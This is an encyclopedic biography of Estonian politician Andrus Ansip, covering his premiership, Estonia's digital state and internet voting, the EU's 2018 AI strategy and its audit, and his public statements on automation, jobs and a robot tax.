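# Andrus Ansip: Estonian prime minister, EU digital commissioner and member of the European Parliament

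## From Tartu to prime minister, and Estonia's digital state

Andrus Ansip, born in Tartu on 1 October 1956, is an Estonian politician who chaired the market-liberal Reform Party from 2004 to 2014. He was mayor of Tartu, Estonia's second city, and later prime minister from April 2005 to March 2014. From 2014 to 2019 he was the European Commission's vice-president for the Digital Single Market, a programme to remove national barriers to online trade, services and data. In April 2018 he presented the European Union's first strategy on artificial intelligence. He then sat in the European Parliament from 2019 to 2024.

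The Commission, the EU's executive, has one commissioner from each member state and proposes laws. The European Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council, made up of national ministers, amend and adopt them. The Commission also publishes policy statements called Communications, which announce plans but are not legally binding. The 2018 AI strategy was a Communication, so any part that needed a law still had to go through Parliament and the Council.

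### Chemist, party official, mayor

Ansip graduated in chemistry from the University of Tartu in 1979 and worked there as an engineer until 1983, with a break for military service. From 1986 to 1988 he worked for the Communist Party's Tartu district committee, as an instructor in its industry department and as head of its organisational department. After Estonia regained independence in 1991, he sat on the board of the People's Bank of Tartu, chaired a privatisation fund and ran a brokerage. The news agency AFP called this change a conversion from communism to economic conservatism in a profile published in The Baltic Times as *Capitalizing on mistakes* (2011).

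He became mayor in September 1998. During his six years in the post he also ran for parliament, and each time gave up his seat to stay in Tartu. The city government switched to digital documents at the end of 2002 and held its first online session on 28 July 2004. Ansip joined from home, one deputy from an island in the Gulf of Riga and another from a café in Pärnu, leaving a single deputy mayor in city hall, according to The Baltic Times' *City officials hold virtual session* (2004). Tartu was following the example of the national cabinet, which had held its first paperless meeting in August 2000. Many Estonians treat that date as the "big bang" of their digital government, the governance scholar Drechsler notes in *Pathfinder* (2018).

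A dispute about ferries brought Ansip into national politics. The economy minister, Meelis Atonen, wanted to replace the ferry monopoly serving Estonia's western islands, but he failed to win over the cabinet and resigned on 9 September 2004. Accounts differ on whether Ansip succeeded him on 13 or 23 September. Gunter (2004), in *Minister resigns over ferry connection issue*, wrote that week that President Arnold Rüütel had approved Ansip on 13 September and that Tartu's council would release him as mayor on the 22nd. The appointment therefore dates from the 13th, and the 23rd was probably his first day after leaving the mayor's office. His first task as minister was to keep the ferries running after the operator's contract ran out on 1 October.

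Two months later, on 21 November 2004, Ansip also took over as chairman of the party after its founder, Siim Kallas, left for Brussels as Estonia's commissioner.

### Three governments

Ansip became prime minister without an election. In March 2005 parliament passed a motion of no confidence in the justice minister, Ken-Marti Vaher, over his anti-corruption plans. The Reform Party voted against its own coalition partner, and Prime Minister Juhan Parts resigned. Ansip formed a new majority with the Centre Party, led by Edgar Savisaar, and the rural People's Union. Parliament approved him by 53 votes to 40 on 12 April (Gunter, 2005, *New Cabinet voted into power*), and he took office the next day, leading Estonia's twelfth government since 1991.

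Estonian governments had been falling about once a year, and Ansip lasted largely because he changed coalition partners when they no longer suited him. In the March 2007 election, helped by economic growth of 11.5% in 2006, the Reform Party won 27.8% of the vote and 31 of the 101 seats, 12 more than before. Ansip became the first prime minister since independence to win re-election. He still dropped the Centre Party, a close second with 29 seats. Deloy, Levy and Laffranque (2007), in *The reform party led by prime minister Andrus Ansip wins the estonian general elections*, attribute the break to taxation, since Ansip wanted to keep a single rate of income tax and cut it from 22% to 18%, while the Centre Party's leader, Savisaar, wanted higher rates for higher incomes. The conservative Pro Patria and Res Publica Union (IRL) and the Social Democrats replaced the Centre Party. Savisaar later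 called making Ansip prime minister one of the biggest regrets of his life.

Ansip's second government was three weeks old when the worst riots since independence broke out. The Bronze Soldier was a Soviet war memorial in central Tallinn, with war graves beside it. Many of Estonia's Russian speakers, about 30% of the population, honoured it as a monument to the defeat of Nazi Germany, while many ethnic Estonians saw it as a symbol of the Soviet occupation. On 27 April 2007 the government moved the statue to a military cemetery away from the centre. Mass protests, two nights of rioting and a wave of denial-of-service attacks on Estonian computer systems followed. Such attacks flood a server with requests until ordinary users cannot reach it, but they do not read or change its data. The decision did Ansip little harm in elections. Few of the people it most offended could vote against him, since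 only about a quarter of Russian speakers had a vote in national elections, by Deloy and colleagues' count.

Then the boom ended. Cheap credit from Nordic banks had fed a property bubble, and in 2009 output fell by 14%. Kattel and Raudla (2022), in *Estonia’s radical transformation*, put the fall at 15% and explain why the government did not devalue the kroon, Estonia's currency. Most household loans were in foreign currency, so a weaker kroon would have made those debts larger. The alternative was to push down wages and public spending. Kattel and Raudla estimate the public cuts of 2008–2010 at almost 15% of GDP and judge that the cuts made the slump worse.

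The cuts also broke up the coalition. On 21 May 2009, after the partners could not agree on the budget, the Social Democrats lost their ministries at Ansip's request. Talks with the People's Union failed, and Reform and IRL governed without a majority for almost two years.

Their aim was to adopt the euro. To join, a country must meet the Maastricht criteria, which limit its deficit, debt and inflation. High inflation had already forced Estonia to postpone entry from 2007 to 2010 at the earliest. The recession brought inflation down, the cuts held the deficit in check, and Estonia adopted the currency on 1 January 2011. The Warsaw think tank OSW rated this the government's greatest success, and described Ansip's government as the first in Estonia to stay in power for a full four-year parliament (OSW's *Andrus Ansip again forms a centre-right government in Estonia* (2011)). Kattel and Raudla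 are less positive, because although growth was back by 2010, output and productivity grew slowly for the rest of the decade. Despite the austerity, the Reform Party rose to 33 seats in the March 2011 election and renewed its coalition with IRL, now with a majority.

The third government lost support in the polls faster than the earlier ones, as people tired of austerity and several party-funding scandals came to light. The centre-left opposition gained. By December 2013 Ansip had become the longest-serving prime minister in the EU. He resigned on 4 March 2014 so that a successor could lead the party into the 2015 election. *Cronología de gobiernos de Estonia (1990-2025)* (Ortiz de Zárate Arce, 2025) records that he had intended Siim Kallas to succeed him, but that Kallas withdrew and the party chose Taavi Rõivas. Rõivas then nominated Ansip for the Commission.

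### How the digital state works

Ansip came to Brussels from "e-Estonia", a country where people can file their taxes, sign contracts and vote from a computer at home. These services depend on a way to identify people and a way to connect databases.

Estonia's identity card is compulsory, and its chip holds two secret keys, each protected by its own PIN. The holder uses one key to log in to services and the other to sign documents. When the holder signs, the chip computes a number from the document and the secret key, and anyone can check that number against a public certificate. The check fails if somebody alters the document afterwards. Estonian law gives such a digital signature the same force as a handwritten one.

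X-Road, which Estonians call X-tee, does the second job. The tax board, the hospitals and the population register each keep their own records, which Estonia never merged into one central database. X-Road is the common set of rules and software they use to request data from each other. A pharmacy looking up a prescription shows how it works, in steps based on X-Road's *Data exchange*, which describes the current software.

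1. The pharmacist logs in to the pharmacy's own program. X-Road takes no part in this. As X-Road's architecture document specifies, the organisation's own system checks the person, and X-Road checks only the organisation.
2. The patient gives a name and identity number. The program writes a request for that person's open prescriptions and passes it to the pharmacy's "security server", a gateway that every member of X-Road must run.
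3. The gateway signs the request with the pharmacy's key, stores a copy in its log and sends it over an encrypted link straight to the gateway of the prescription database. There is no central exchange in the middle that could read it.
4. The second gateway checks the signature and looks up whether this pharmacy has permission to use this service. If so, it hands the request to the database.
5. The answer travels back the same way, again with a signature and a log entry, and the prescription appears on the pharmacist's screen.

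Both sides now hold a signed record of the question and the answer. According to X-Road's documentation, the gateways periodically timestamp these logs so that neither side can later deny the exchange or secretly alter the record. Because of how the first step works, X-Road can establish only that a given pharmacy asked, and an investigator must rely on the pharmacy's own records to identify the person who made the request.

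Kattel and Raudla count more than 2,300 public and private services on X-Road and over 2.5 billion transactions a year, in a country of 1.3 million people. They also repeat a government claim that the system saves more than 800 years of working time annually, which deserves less trust than the counts. Drechsler calls a nearly identical figure an off-the-cuff calculation because it assumes that people would have wasted as much time as possible on errands they might never have run.

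Most of this was in place before Ansip entered national politics:

| Component | Decision | First use | Ansip's post at first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Road | Project from about 1998, under Mart Siimann | December 2001, under Mart Laar | Mayor of Tartu |
| Identity card and digital signature | Laws of 1999 and 2000, under Siimann and then Laar | First cards in February 2002, under Siim Kallas | Mayor of Tartu |
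| Internet voting | Election laws of 2002, under Kallas | October 2005, under Ansip | Prime minister |

Sources differ slightly on the dates. Kattel and Raudla place both the card and X-Road in 2001. They are right about X-Road, which began national deployment on 17 December 2001, according to X-Road's *Project “X-tee” or “Ristmik”*, three weeks before Laar resigned. The first cards came slightly later, in February 2002, when President Rüütel and his spouse received theirs, according to Sirviö's *Estonia and Finland*. Digital prescriptions, the service in the example above, started in January 2010, under Ansip's second government.

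### Internet voting and its critics

An Estonian who votes online downloads a program, logs in with their identity card, picks a candidate and confirms the choice with their signing PIN. The program encrypts the vote before sending it. Because someone might watch and pressure a person voting at home, Estonia lets people vote again. NDI's *Internet Voting in Estonia* (2013) explains that only the last online vote counts and that a paper ballot cancels all online votes. A voter under pressure can therefore comply and change the vote later.

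Online voting grew quickly. In the local elections of October 2005, when Ansip had been prime minister for six months, 9,317 people voted online, almost 2% of voters. In March 2007 Estonia became the first country to elect a national parliament partly over the internet. The 30,275 people who voted online, including Ansip, cast 5.4% of the votes. *The Application of I-voting for Estonian Parliamentary Elections of 2011*, by Heiberg, Laud and Willemson, reports that more than 140,000 people voted online in the 2011 parliamentary election, casting 24.3% of the votes.

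In 2007 Ansip's Reform Party took 34.5% of the online vote against 27.8% overall, while the Centre Party took 9.1% online against 26.1% overall. Kitsing (2013), in *The Estonian experience shows that while online voting is faster and cheaper*, observes that the parties that did well online had pushed for the system, and that the losers criticised it. Kitsing also reports, in the rest of the title, that online voting has not increased turnout. This suggests that the advantage was smaller than it looks, since most online voters would presumably have voted for the same parties on paper.

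The most serious technical criticism came in May 2014, two months after Ansip left office. An international team had attended the October 2013 municipal elections as accredited observers, read the published source code and rebuilt the system in a laboratory to attack it. *Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System* (Springall, Finkenauer and colleagues, 2014) reports the results. One attack targeted the server that decrypts and counts the votes. The researchers put malicious code on a computer used to prepare the election, and the code spread on the installation discs to the counting server, where it changed the result while the routine integrity checks still passed. In another attack, malware on a voter's computer recorded the PINs as the voter typed them, then cast a replacement vote the next time the voter inserted the card, perhaps for banking.

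The team also found poor procedures. The electoral authorities' own videos showed staff typing passwords in view of the camera and preparing the voters' software on insecure personal computers. The team's *Executive Summary* (2014) blames the weakness on the design's age, as its makers had not accounted for hostile states. Estonia had already suffered attacks in 2007, which the researchers describe as attributed to Russia. They urged Estonia to stop using the system immediately.

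The National Election Committee replied that Estonia had used online voting in six elections without a single incident that influenced the outcome. Government representatives went further, dismissing the findings as unconstructive and possibly malicious and the researchers as relatively little known, according to ERR News' *Government Calls Group's Criticism of National E-Voting System Unfair*. The researchers answered in *Our response to the National Election Committee’s statement* that a well-resourced attacker could have stolen votes without leaving a trace, so the committee could not prove that nobody had. They were right on that point, because a clean record is weak evidence against an attack designed to be undetectable. But they had shown only in a laboratory that such an attack was possible, and they had no evidence that anyone had carried one out. Estonia kept online voting and introduced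 a reworked system for the 2017 local elections, so the 2014 findings do not describe the current system.

### Whose achievement?

Drechsler, who observed this closely as a professor in Estonia, mainly credits Mart Laar, prime minister from 1992 to 1994 and again from 1999 to 2002, and Laar's adviser Linnar Viik, whom Laar let act almost as an independent minister. Kattel and Raudla spread the credit more widely. They find a loose network of officials, bankers, academics and people from small software firms who knew one another and moved between public and private jobs, with no master plan or central digital office. Cybernetica, which took the lead in building the X-Road pilot, had itself grown out of a research institute of the Academy of Sciences. On either account, Ansip did not design the digital state. His party has a better claim to credit, since it sat in every government from March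 1999 to November 2016 and, under Siim Kallas, led the one that wrote internet voting into law.

The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications, rather than Ansip himself, ran digital policy while he was prime minister. He had headed the ministry for seven months in 2004 and 2005. His coalition partners then held the post, first Savisaar until 2007 and then Juhan Parts, whose government Ansip's party had helped to bring down, until 2014. Savisaar was the minister when Estonia held its first national election with online voting, a system from which his Centre Party lost the most.

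Ansip can claim that Estonia's digital state grew and lasted under him. Drechsler describes the years from about 2005 as a gap, when people in the field felt that Estonia had lost its lead in new ideas, and he credits internet voting with rescuing the country's reputation. This happened while Ansip was prime minister, but it was not inevitable. Springall and colleagues mention that one major party repeatedly called for an end to online voting. If they mean the Centre Party, as Kitsing's account suggests, Ansip's choice of coalition partners in 2007 may have done more for the system than any of his digital policies. His role should not be overstated, because Kattel and Raudla report constant cross-party support for the wider digital programme, and another prime minister would very likely have kept X-Road and the ID card. In 2013, near the end of Ansip's time in office, the government hired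 Taavi Kotka, the former head of one of the country's largest software companies, as its chief information officer. Kotka's best-known project, a digital identity for foreigners called e-residency, started only after Ansip had left.

Estonia's reputation for digital government was somewhat better than the facts supported. Drechsler checked the standard international rankings in September 2018 and found Estonia first in none of them, though often in the top five. It later ranked first for digital public services in the EU's 2022 index, but scored well below the average for internet connections. Estonia had been good at digital government for a long time, and Ansip had been prime minister for nine of those years, which made him better qualified to be digital commissioner than most politicians.

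## The 2018 AI strategy: how it was made, what it promised and what came of it

The post Ansip took up in November 2014 had a broad remit but no department of its own. Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's new president, had placed vice-presidents above the other commissioners but left those commissioners in control of the civil servants. In *Mission letter*, Juncker (2014) told Ansip to coordinate the work of seven commissioners, from justice to agriculture. Ansip's only real power over them was that, as a general rule, a new initiative would reach the Commission's agenda only if a vice-president recommended it. He could therefore hold up a colleague's proposal, and he represented the Commission on digital matters before Parliament and the Council. But he needed other commissioners' departments to draft a law, and Juncker also promised to listen closely to the vice-presidents for better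 regulation and for the budget.

DG CONNECT, the main department for digital policy, answered to Günther Oettinger, the German commissioner for the digital economy. *The New Juncker Commission* (Blackman and Renda, 2014) describes considerable overlap between Ansip's brief and Oettinger's, as both included telecoms, copyright and a six-month deadline for new legislation. Oettinger then moved to the budget portfolio, and Ansip also held the digital economy portfolio from 1 January 2017, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *President Juncker temporarily assigns the Digital Economy and Society portfolio* (2016). Mariya Gabriel, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament, took it over that July, so Ansip was directly in charge of a department for only about six months of his five years as commissioner. Roberto Viola, DG CONNECT's director-general from 2015, stayed through these changes.

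The best-known result of the Digital Single Market programme was the end of roaming charges, the surcharges for using a phone in another EU country, in June 2017. Ansip had inherited the proposal from his predecessor, Neelie Kroes, as part of a telecoms package that, according to Blackman and Renda, was in limbo when he arrived. A law against geo-blocking, the practice of turning away online shoppers because of where they live, took effect in December 2018. The regulation on the free flow of non-personal data, passed in November 2018, stops governments from making companies store such data inside the country, except for reasons of public security. Ministers adopted the new copyright directive on 15 April 2019, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital single market*, after a bitter dispute over how much responsibility online platforms should bear for what their users upload.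 The directive also allows researchers to run software over large collections of text to find patterns, which matters for training AI.

Parliament and the Council were slow at first. By October 2017 they had adopted only 6 of 24 proposals, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Vice-President Ansip in Tallinn for the Digital Summit* (2018). By 12 September 2018 they had agreed on 19 of 30, according to the Irish Department of Business, Enterprise and Innovation's *Digital Single Market Bulletin* (2018). A month later Ansip put the share at more than two-thirds, which would have required two more agreements. That is plausible, since CENTR's *EU Policy Update* (2019) lists seven files as still open at the start of 2019. They still had not agreed on one of these, the ePrivacy Regulation on the confidentiality of online communications, when the Juncker Commission left office, as the law firm Taylor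 Wessing (2019) noted in its review of the programme.

### How AI reached the agenda

None of the main files was about AI, and the subject was not in Ansip's mission letter. The European Parliament raised it first, in a February 2017 resolution asking the Commission for civil law rules on robotics, mainly to settle who pays when an autonomous machine causes harm. Members also wanted the Commission to consider a special legal status, "electronic persons", for the most advanced robots.

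In May 2017 the European Commission published a mid-term review of the Digital Single Market, in which it stressed that Europe should lead in developing AI. The strategy that followed a year later, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), cites this review as a starting point. Ansip held both digital posts when the review appeared, which matters for his share of the credit.

Four months later Estonia, which then chaired the Council, invited the EU's heads of government to the Tallinn Digital Summit. In The Baltic Times' *Estonian PM says EU almost at finish line*, Jüri Ratas, Estonia's prime minister, afterwards credited the leaders who met there with setting the direction of digital policy, and thanked Ansip among others. The summit's effect on AI policy is less clear. Juncker used it to press for the unfinished Digital Single Market laws, and the Commission did not mention it in the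 strategy. The Commission instead cited the European Council, the regular meeting of national leaders, which in October 2017 had called for "a sense of urgency" about AI and invited the Commission to propose a European approach.

Some governments were already acting alone. France, for example, presented a national strategy on 29 March 2018, with €1.5 billion over five years. On 10 April, 24 of the 28 member states and Norway signed a declaration promising to work together on AI. The other four, Croatia, Cyprus, Greece and Romania, joined later that year. The Commission published its strategy on 25 April.

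The strategy was a Communication, which comes from the Commission as a whole, so it has no single author. Gabriel held the digital portfolio, Viola ran the department responsible for it, and Elżbieta Bieńkowska, the industry commissioner, dealt with product safety. Ansip coordinated them. According to Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence* (2018), Bieńkowska assured journalists at the launch on 25 April 2018 that robots would never be treated as humans, which ruled out Parliament's idea of electronic persons.

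### Three parts

The Commission started from the view that Europe had good researchers but too little money. It cited figures from the consultancy McKinsey showing that private investment in AI in 2016 was roughly €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. It also worried that European companies would not use the technology, since only one in ten small and medium-sized firms analysed large data sets in 2017.

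The first part of the strategy dealt with investment and data. The Commission promised to support research centres, to set up test sites for AI products in fields such as healthcare and farming, and to build an "AI-on-demand platform", a single website where companies could find data, computing power and algorithms. More than 400 Digital Innovation Hubs, regional advice centres, would help firms that did not know how to start using AI. In the Commission's example, a small maker of metal car parts asks its hub for advice, and experts visit the factory, propose a way to improve production with AI and install it, partly at EU expense. To increase the supply of data, the Commission proposed to open up more public records and issued guidance for companies on sharing their data.

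The Commission had less to offer on jobs and skills, because member states are responsible for education and labour policy. It expected AI to affect low-skilled work more than earlier digital technology had, and it counted at least 350,000 vacancies for computing specialists. It proposed retraining schemes for occupations at risk, traineeships and studies of the labour market. It also proposed that an EU fund, which at the time helped workers whose jobs had moved abroad, should help those who lost work to automation as well.

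The third part, on ethics and law, relied on existing rules rather than a new AI law. These were chiefly the data protection regulation, which was to apply from May 2018 and gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions. The Commission promised draft ethics guidelines by the end of the year and, by mid-2019, guidance on product liability and a report on gaps in the safety rules. It would review existing laws if they proved inadequate. Industry and trade unions received the strategy fairly well, Agence Europe reported, but the consumer organisation BEUC wanted firmer action on liability and safety. The next Commission proposed the binding AI Act.

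### Where the €20 billion came from

The strategy's most quoted figure was €20 billion. The Commission started from a rough estimate that public and private spending on AI research and development in the EU had totalled €4–5 billion in 2017. Officials had taken total spending on computing research and assumed that about 13% of it went to AI, because that was AI's share of the Commission's own computing research budget.

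The Commission then raised its own spending by around 70%, to €1.5 billion for 2018–2020, or €500 million a year. It expected this to bring in another €2.5 billion through existing partnerships with industry, for example in robotics, making €4 billion over three years. The Commission calculated that if governments and other companies made "similar investment efforts", the total would reach about €7 billion a year. Over three years that comes to €21 billion, hence the figure of "more than EUR 20 billion by the end of 2020".

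So about €16 billion of the €20 billion target had to come from governments and companies that had not promised it. The target was less ambitious than it sounds, because three years of spending at the 2017 level would have come to €12–15 billion.

This €20 billion is easy to confuse with the strategy's target for the decade after 2020, which was more than €20 billion *every year*. That was nearly three times the annual rate the Commission hoped to reach by 2020, and the strategy gave no calculation for how Europe would get there.

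Whether Europe reached the three-year target depends on what counts as investment in AI. In *AI Watch*, a study by Commission staff, Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022) estimated the total for 2020 alone at €12.7–16 billion. Adding the amounts their growth figures imply for 2018 and 2019 gives roughly €31–37 billion, far above the target. But they counted salaries of computing specialists, training, software, data and brand-building, while the Commission's 2017 baseline covered only research and development. Research and development made up about 30% of their 2020 total. If that share held in all three years, spending on research and development was €9–11 billion, about half the target. The comparison is approximate, partly because the later study leaves out the United Kingdom.

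The estimates also vary considerably with the method. An earlier edition, the Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch*, put investment in 2019 at €7.9–9 billion, whereas the 2022 figures imply €10.6–12.5 billion for the same year.

### The risks it named

The Commission listed the risks of AI as safety and liability, criminal use and attacks, and bias and discrimination. It mentioned that advanced robots might behave in ways nobody had foreseen when they went into service, and treated this as a question of product safety and compensation. It also wanted people to know whether they were talking to a machine, and to be able to get its decisions checked.

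The strategy did not discuss the possibility that humans might lose control of advanced AI. The closest it came was a footnote that linked to the Asilomar AI principles, which researchers drew up at a conference in California in 2017, among several "similar efforts" that might inspire the ethics guidelines. Several of those principles concern superintelligence and the control of systems that improve themselves, but the Commission did not describe them. The strategy's examples of AI were voice assistants, spam filters, translation software and self-driving cars.

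### Forum, experts, plan and guidelines

In June 2018, on schedule, the Commission opened the European AI Alliance, an online forum that anyone could join, and appointed the High-Level Expert Group, whose 52 members came from universities, companies and civil society. The expert group wrote the guidelines and the Alliance commented on them, although under the strategy the Alliance was meant to develop them.

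The Coordinated Plan followed on 7 December 2018. The Commission had negotiated it with the member states, Norway and Switzerland, and it covered investment, data, talent and trust. According to the Irish bulletin, it encouraged every member state to adopt a national AI strategy, including investment levels, by mid-2019. The Commission would set up an investment fund for AI and blockchain companies and bring together the separate industry partnerships for robotics and big data under one research agenda. The plan repeated the target of €20 billion by the end of 2020. It did not specify how much each country should contribute, which the auditors later criticised.

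The expert group published draft guidelines on 18 December 2018 and took comments for a month. The final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which were voluntary, appeared on 8 April 2019, a few months before Ansip left the Commission. They set seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Oversight meant that people should be able to intervene in a system's work or decide not to use it, so the guidelines came closer to the question of control than the Commission's strategy had.

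### The 2024 audit

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's independent financial auditor, published the fullest outside assessment of the programme in May 2024. It covered the 2018 and 2021 versions of the Coordinated Plan, the measures to help companies bring AI to market, and EU-funded AI research from 2014 to 2022, but not the AI Act.

The auditors called the plans comprehensive and broadly in line with international best practice, and credited the EU with examining the risks of AI early. But they criticised how the plans were carried out. Coordination with governments had had only "limited effects", because the Commission lacked the tools to influence them and the information to know what they were doing. It had no proper system for tracking how AI investments performed, although in 2018 it had promised to assess progress regularly. Five years on, four countries still had no AI strategy.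 The test sites, the shared data spaces and the AI-on-demand platform had all been slow to start.

Meanwhile, the gap in AI investment between the United States and the EU more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion, according to estimates the auditors cited. This does not prove that the strategy failed, since EU investment was also growing and nobody knows what it would have been without a plan, but closing the gap was one of the strategy's main purposes. In 2023 AI companies raised €55 billion in venture capital in the United States, €18 billion in China and €8 billion in the EU, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024).

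The Commission did better with its own money at first, nearly reaching its €1.5 billion target for 2018–2020. In 2021 and 2022 it fell €600 million short of a €2 billion target, which the auditors attributed to the late adoption of Horizon Europe, the EU's new research programme. They were also unimpressed by the results of the research. In one project on cybersecurity for autonomous cars, the plan for using the results grew from 8 pages to 117, but the project led to no product. The previous programme, Horizon 2020, produced an average of 0.65 patent applications for every €10 million spent on AI, compared with 0.87 across the whole programme. Patents are a crude measure, though, because much of the useful output in AI is software.

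The European Commission disputed the shortfall in its published reply. It said it had mobilised more than €3 billion for AI in 2021 and 2022, over twice what the auditors had found. The two figures probably measured different things, because the Commission's referred to money in calls for proposals and relied on a newer method of tagging projects that counts the use of AI in every part of Horizon Europe. The Commission also argued that infrastructure takes years to build and that the test sites and hubs were running by March 2024, after the period the auditors had examined.

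The Council of the EU gave its view on 5 November 2024, in the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024). On most of the disputed points the ministers sided with the Commission:

| The auditors' recommendation | Commission | Council |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess the EU's investment targets | Accepted | Agreed |
| Agree on national investment targets | Rejected | Warned that prescriptive targets could distort investment |
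| Monitor the plan's progress regularly | Accepted | Welcomed the Commission's new monitoring work |
| Consider a financing scheme for small AI companies | Rejected | Doubted its flexibility and suggested private money |
| Give small companies a single access point to AI facilities | Accepted | Supported |
| Tag AI spending across the whole EU budget | Rejected | Preferred to put the effort into using research results |
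| Set performance targets and indicators for AI | Rejected | Agreed with the aim and asked the Commission to review the need |
| Do more to bring research results to market | Accepted | Supported |

The Commission's refusal to tag spending is the hardest to defend. It argued that the EU's budget agreement requires tracking only for climate, biodiversity and gender equality, and that more tracking would burden everyone who receives EU money. Yet it had just used tags in Horizon Europe to answer the charge of underspending. Its refusal to set national targets is more defensible, because 27 governments under pressure to meet a target might well all fund the same fashionable projects.

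The Commission accepted that generative AI had made its 2018 target of €20 billion useless as a benchmark, and the Council asked it to set new targets and revise the Coordinated Plan.

### EU investment in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, Juncker's successor, announced InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and the EU was to add €50 billion. *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026) calls the total a tenfold increase on the ambition of 2018. That is true of the 2018 strategy's three-year target, but the strategy also aimed for over €20 billion a year for a decade, which comes to more than €200 billion.

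The larger change is in what the money is for. In 2018 the Commission regarded supercomputers mainly as tools for scientists, and it planned to spend its AI money largely on research and on helping small firms adopt the technology. It now treats computing power as essential to Europe's economy. It supports "AI Factories", which give start-ups and researchers access to supercomputers, and InvestAI includes a planned €20 billion fund for up to five much larger "gigafactories". The EU amended its supercomputing law in 2026 to allow for them.

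Outsiders still cannot trace the EU's spending on AI. Warso and Keseru found in June 2026 that the EU had no consistent way of tagging it, and that published figures often mixed actual spending with pledges and hopes. The EU's regional funds, for instance, have no spending code for AI, so a grant for an AI project appears in the accounts as digital or innovation spending.

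## What Ansip said about AI, jobs and risk

Ansip spoke publicly about automation well before the Commission had an AI strategy. In 2016 and 2017 the questions he was asked were mostly about robots and jobs. From 2018 he had AI policies to present, and he spoke more about money, data and ethics. His sharpest warnings were about Russia and China. Many of his best-known lines on AI come from press releases, which a commissioner's staff usually write, so his answers to journalists and conference hosts are a better guide to what he thought.

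### Jobs

Ansip was at first cautious about automation's effect on jobs. In *Beyond the 21st century*, an article for The Parliament Magazine of 21 November 2016, he wrote that automation replaced some jobs and created others, and that it was "hard at this stage to say" whether the net effect was positive. He said much of the workforce would need new skills either way, and pointed to a possible shortage of more than 800,000 computing specialists in Europe by 2020.

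By March 2017 he sounded surer. He told manufacturers in Brussels, "I do not believe in the mass unemployment scenario," though he added that nobody really knew how far digital change would affect jobs. He argued that people had also feared the Industrial Revolution, which created millions of jobs in the longer term. He also cited the app economy, which he expected to grow from about two million jobs in Europe in 2015 to 4.8 million in 2018. He accepted that robots would displace some workers, such as receptionists and drivers, and proposed retraining as the main response, according to Science|Business' *Robots are coming, but not for your job, says EU digital chief* (2017), which dates the speech to 8 March. EU Bulletin's *EU Going Digital and the Future of Jobs* (2017) dates it to 7 March and quotes him as saying that people at risk "need and deserve our help".

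On 1 June 2017, at the Pioneers technology conference in Vienna, he went further, saying that "progress always created more jobs than progress used to destroy". In the same answer he said that a lot of people would lose their jobs, and that governments and employers had to provide them with new skills. CNBC, which hosted the panel, reported that he warned people should be afraid of AI's effect on jobs, in an article reprinted in Amwal Al Ghad as *Bill Gates wants to tax robots*. He actually said, more mildly, that people "have a right to be afraid".

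Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Earlier technologies destroyed some jobs but eventually created more.
2. Robots and AI will do the same.
3. People who lose their jobs can learn to do the new ones.
4. Governments and employers will train them in time.

Ansip's historical argument is sound over the long run. Kaja Kallas, a party colleague who later became prime minister, had made the same case on the Reform Party's website in November 2015, citing graphs by the economist Maarten Goos that showed employment growing alongside mechanisation after the Industrial Revolution. But new jobs can come too late for the people who lost the old ones. A weaver who lost his living in the 1810s, for example, gained little from the railway jobs of the 1850s. Participants at a discussion summarised in Friends of Europe's *Work, skills and economic growth* also expected new kinds of work to appear,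 but noted that earlier industrial upheavals had caused dislocation first.

The app economy is weaker evidence. The figure of 4.8 million jobs was a forecast and included indirect jobs, some of which would probably have existed anyway. Ansip also did not subtract the jobs that apps replaced, so the figure cannot show whether total employment rose.

AI's effect on jobs depends mostly on whether it resembles earlier machines, which took over some tasks while people moved to tasks the machines could not do. That pattern might not hold for one of Goos's categories, described in Kallas's article, which is work that only humans will be able to do "at first". If machines learn the new tasks about as quickly as people do, past job creation is a poor guide to the future. European Business Review's *Should economists be worried about artificial intelligence?* (2017), published the same week as Ansip's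 Brussels speech, suggested another difference, that new technology now arrives and spreads faster. Workers would then have less time to retrain.

Retraining also helps only if there are jobs to move into. In 2016 computing looked like a safe choice, but AI systems can now write a good deal of software, and someone who retrained as a programmer on that advice may face the same problem again.

Unemployment in the EU kept falling until the pandemic, so Ansip was right about the years just after he spoke. But those years came before the spread of AI that can write, program and answer customers, so they are a poor test of how it will affect jobs. The more cautious view he gave in 2016 fitted the evidence better than his 2017 claim, in which he said "always".

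### Robot tax and basic income

The Vienna panel also asked Ansip about a tax on robots, which Microsoft's founder, Bill Gates, had proposed that February. Gates gave the example of a factory worker who does $50,000 of work a year and pays tax on that income. If a robot takes over the job, the state loses that tax, so Gates wanted to tax the robot at a similar level. Its owner or maker would pay, and the money would help retrain workers. According to *EU Commissioner Says No to Bill Gates' Robot Tax Idea* (Samuelson, 2017), Gates also wanted to slow automation somewhat, to give society more time to manage the change.

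Ansip rejected a tax on robots, saying "No way. No way." He argued that taxes influence behaviour, so it made sense to tax bad habits such as pollution, smoking or alcohol, but he did not want to tax progress and let others take the lead in AI. The European Parliament had already turned the idea down in February, and Quartz's *Tax the robots?* found few supporters for it. The American economist Larry Summers had objected that it is unclear what counts as a robot, and that a high enough tax would stop anyone from making them.

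Ansip's comparison with smoking answers only half of Gates's case. Governments tax wages to raise money, not to discourage work. If machines replace many workers, that revenue shrinks, even if the progress is welcome. Friends of Europe's *The tax shortfall of the robots* makes this point and adds that robots do not buy anything, retelling an old story in which the carmaker Henry Ford shows the union leader Walter Reuther an automated assembly line and Reuther replies that the robots won't be buying Ford's cars.

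Ansip's argument about competition was stronger. Companies can put their robots in another country, so a robot tax charged only in Europe would drive some investment away. That is a good reason not to tax robots, but a government might still replace lost income tax in other ways, such as by taxing profits or consumption.

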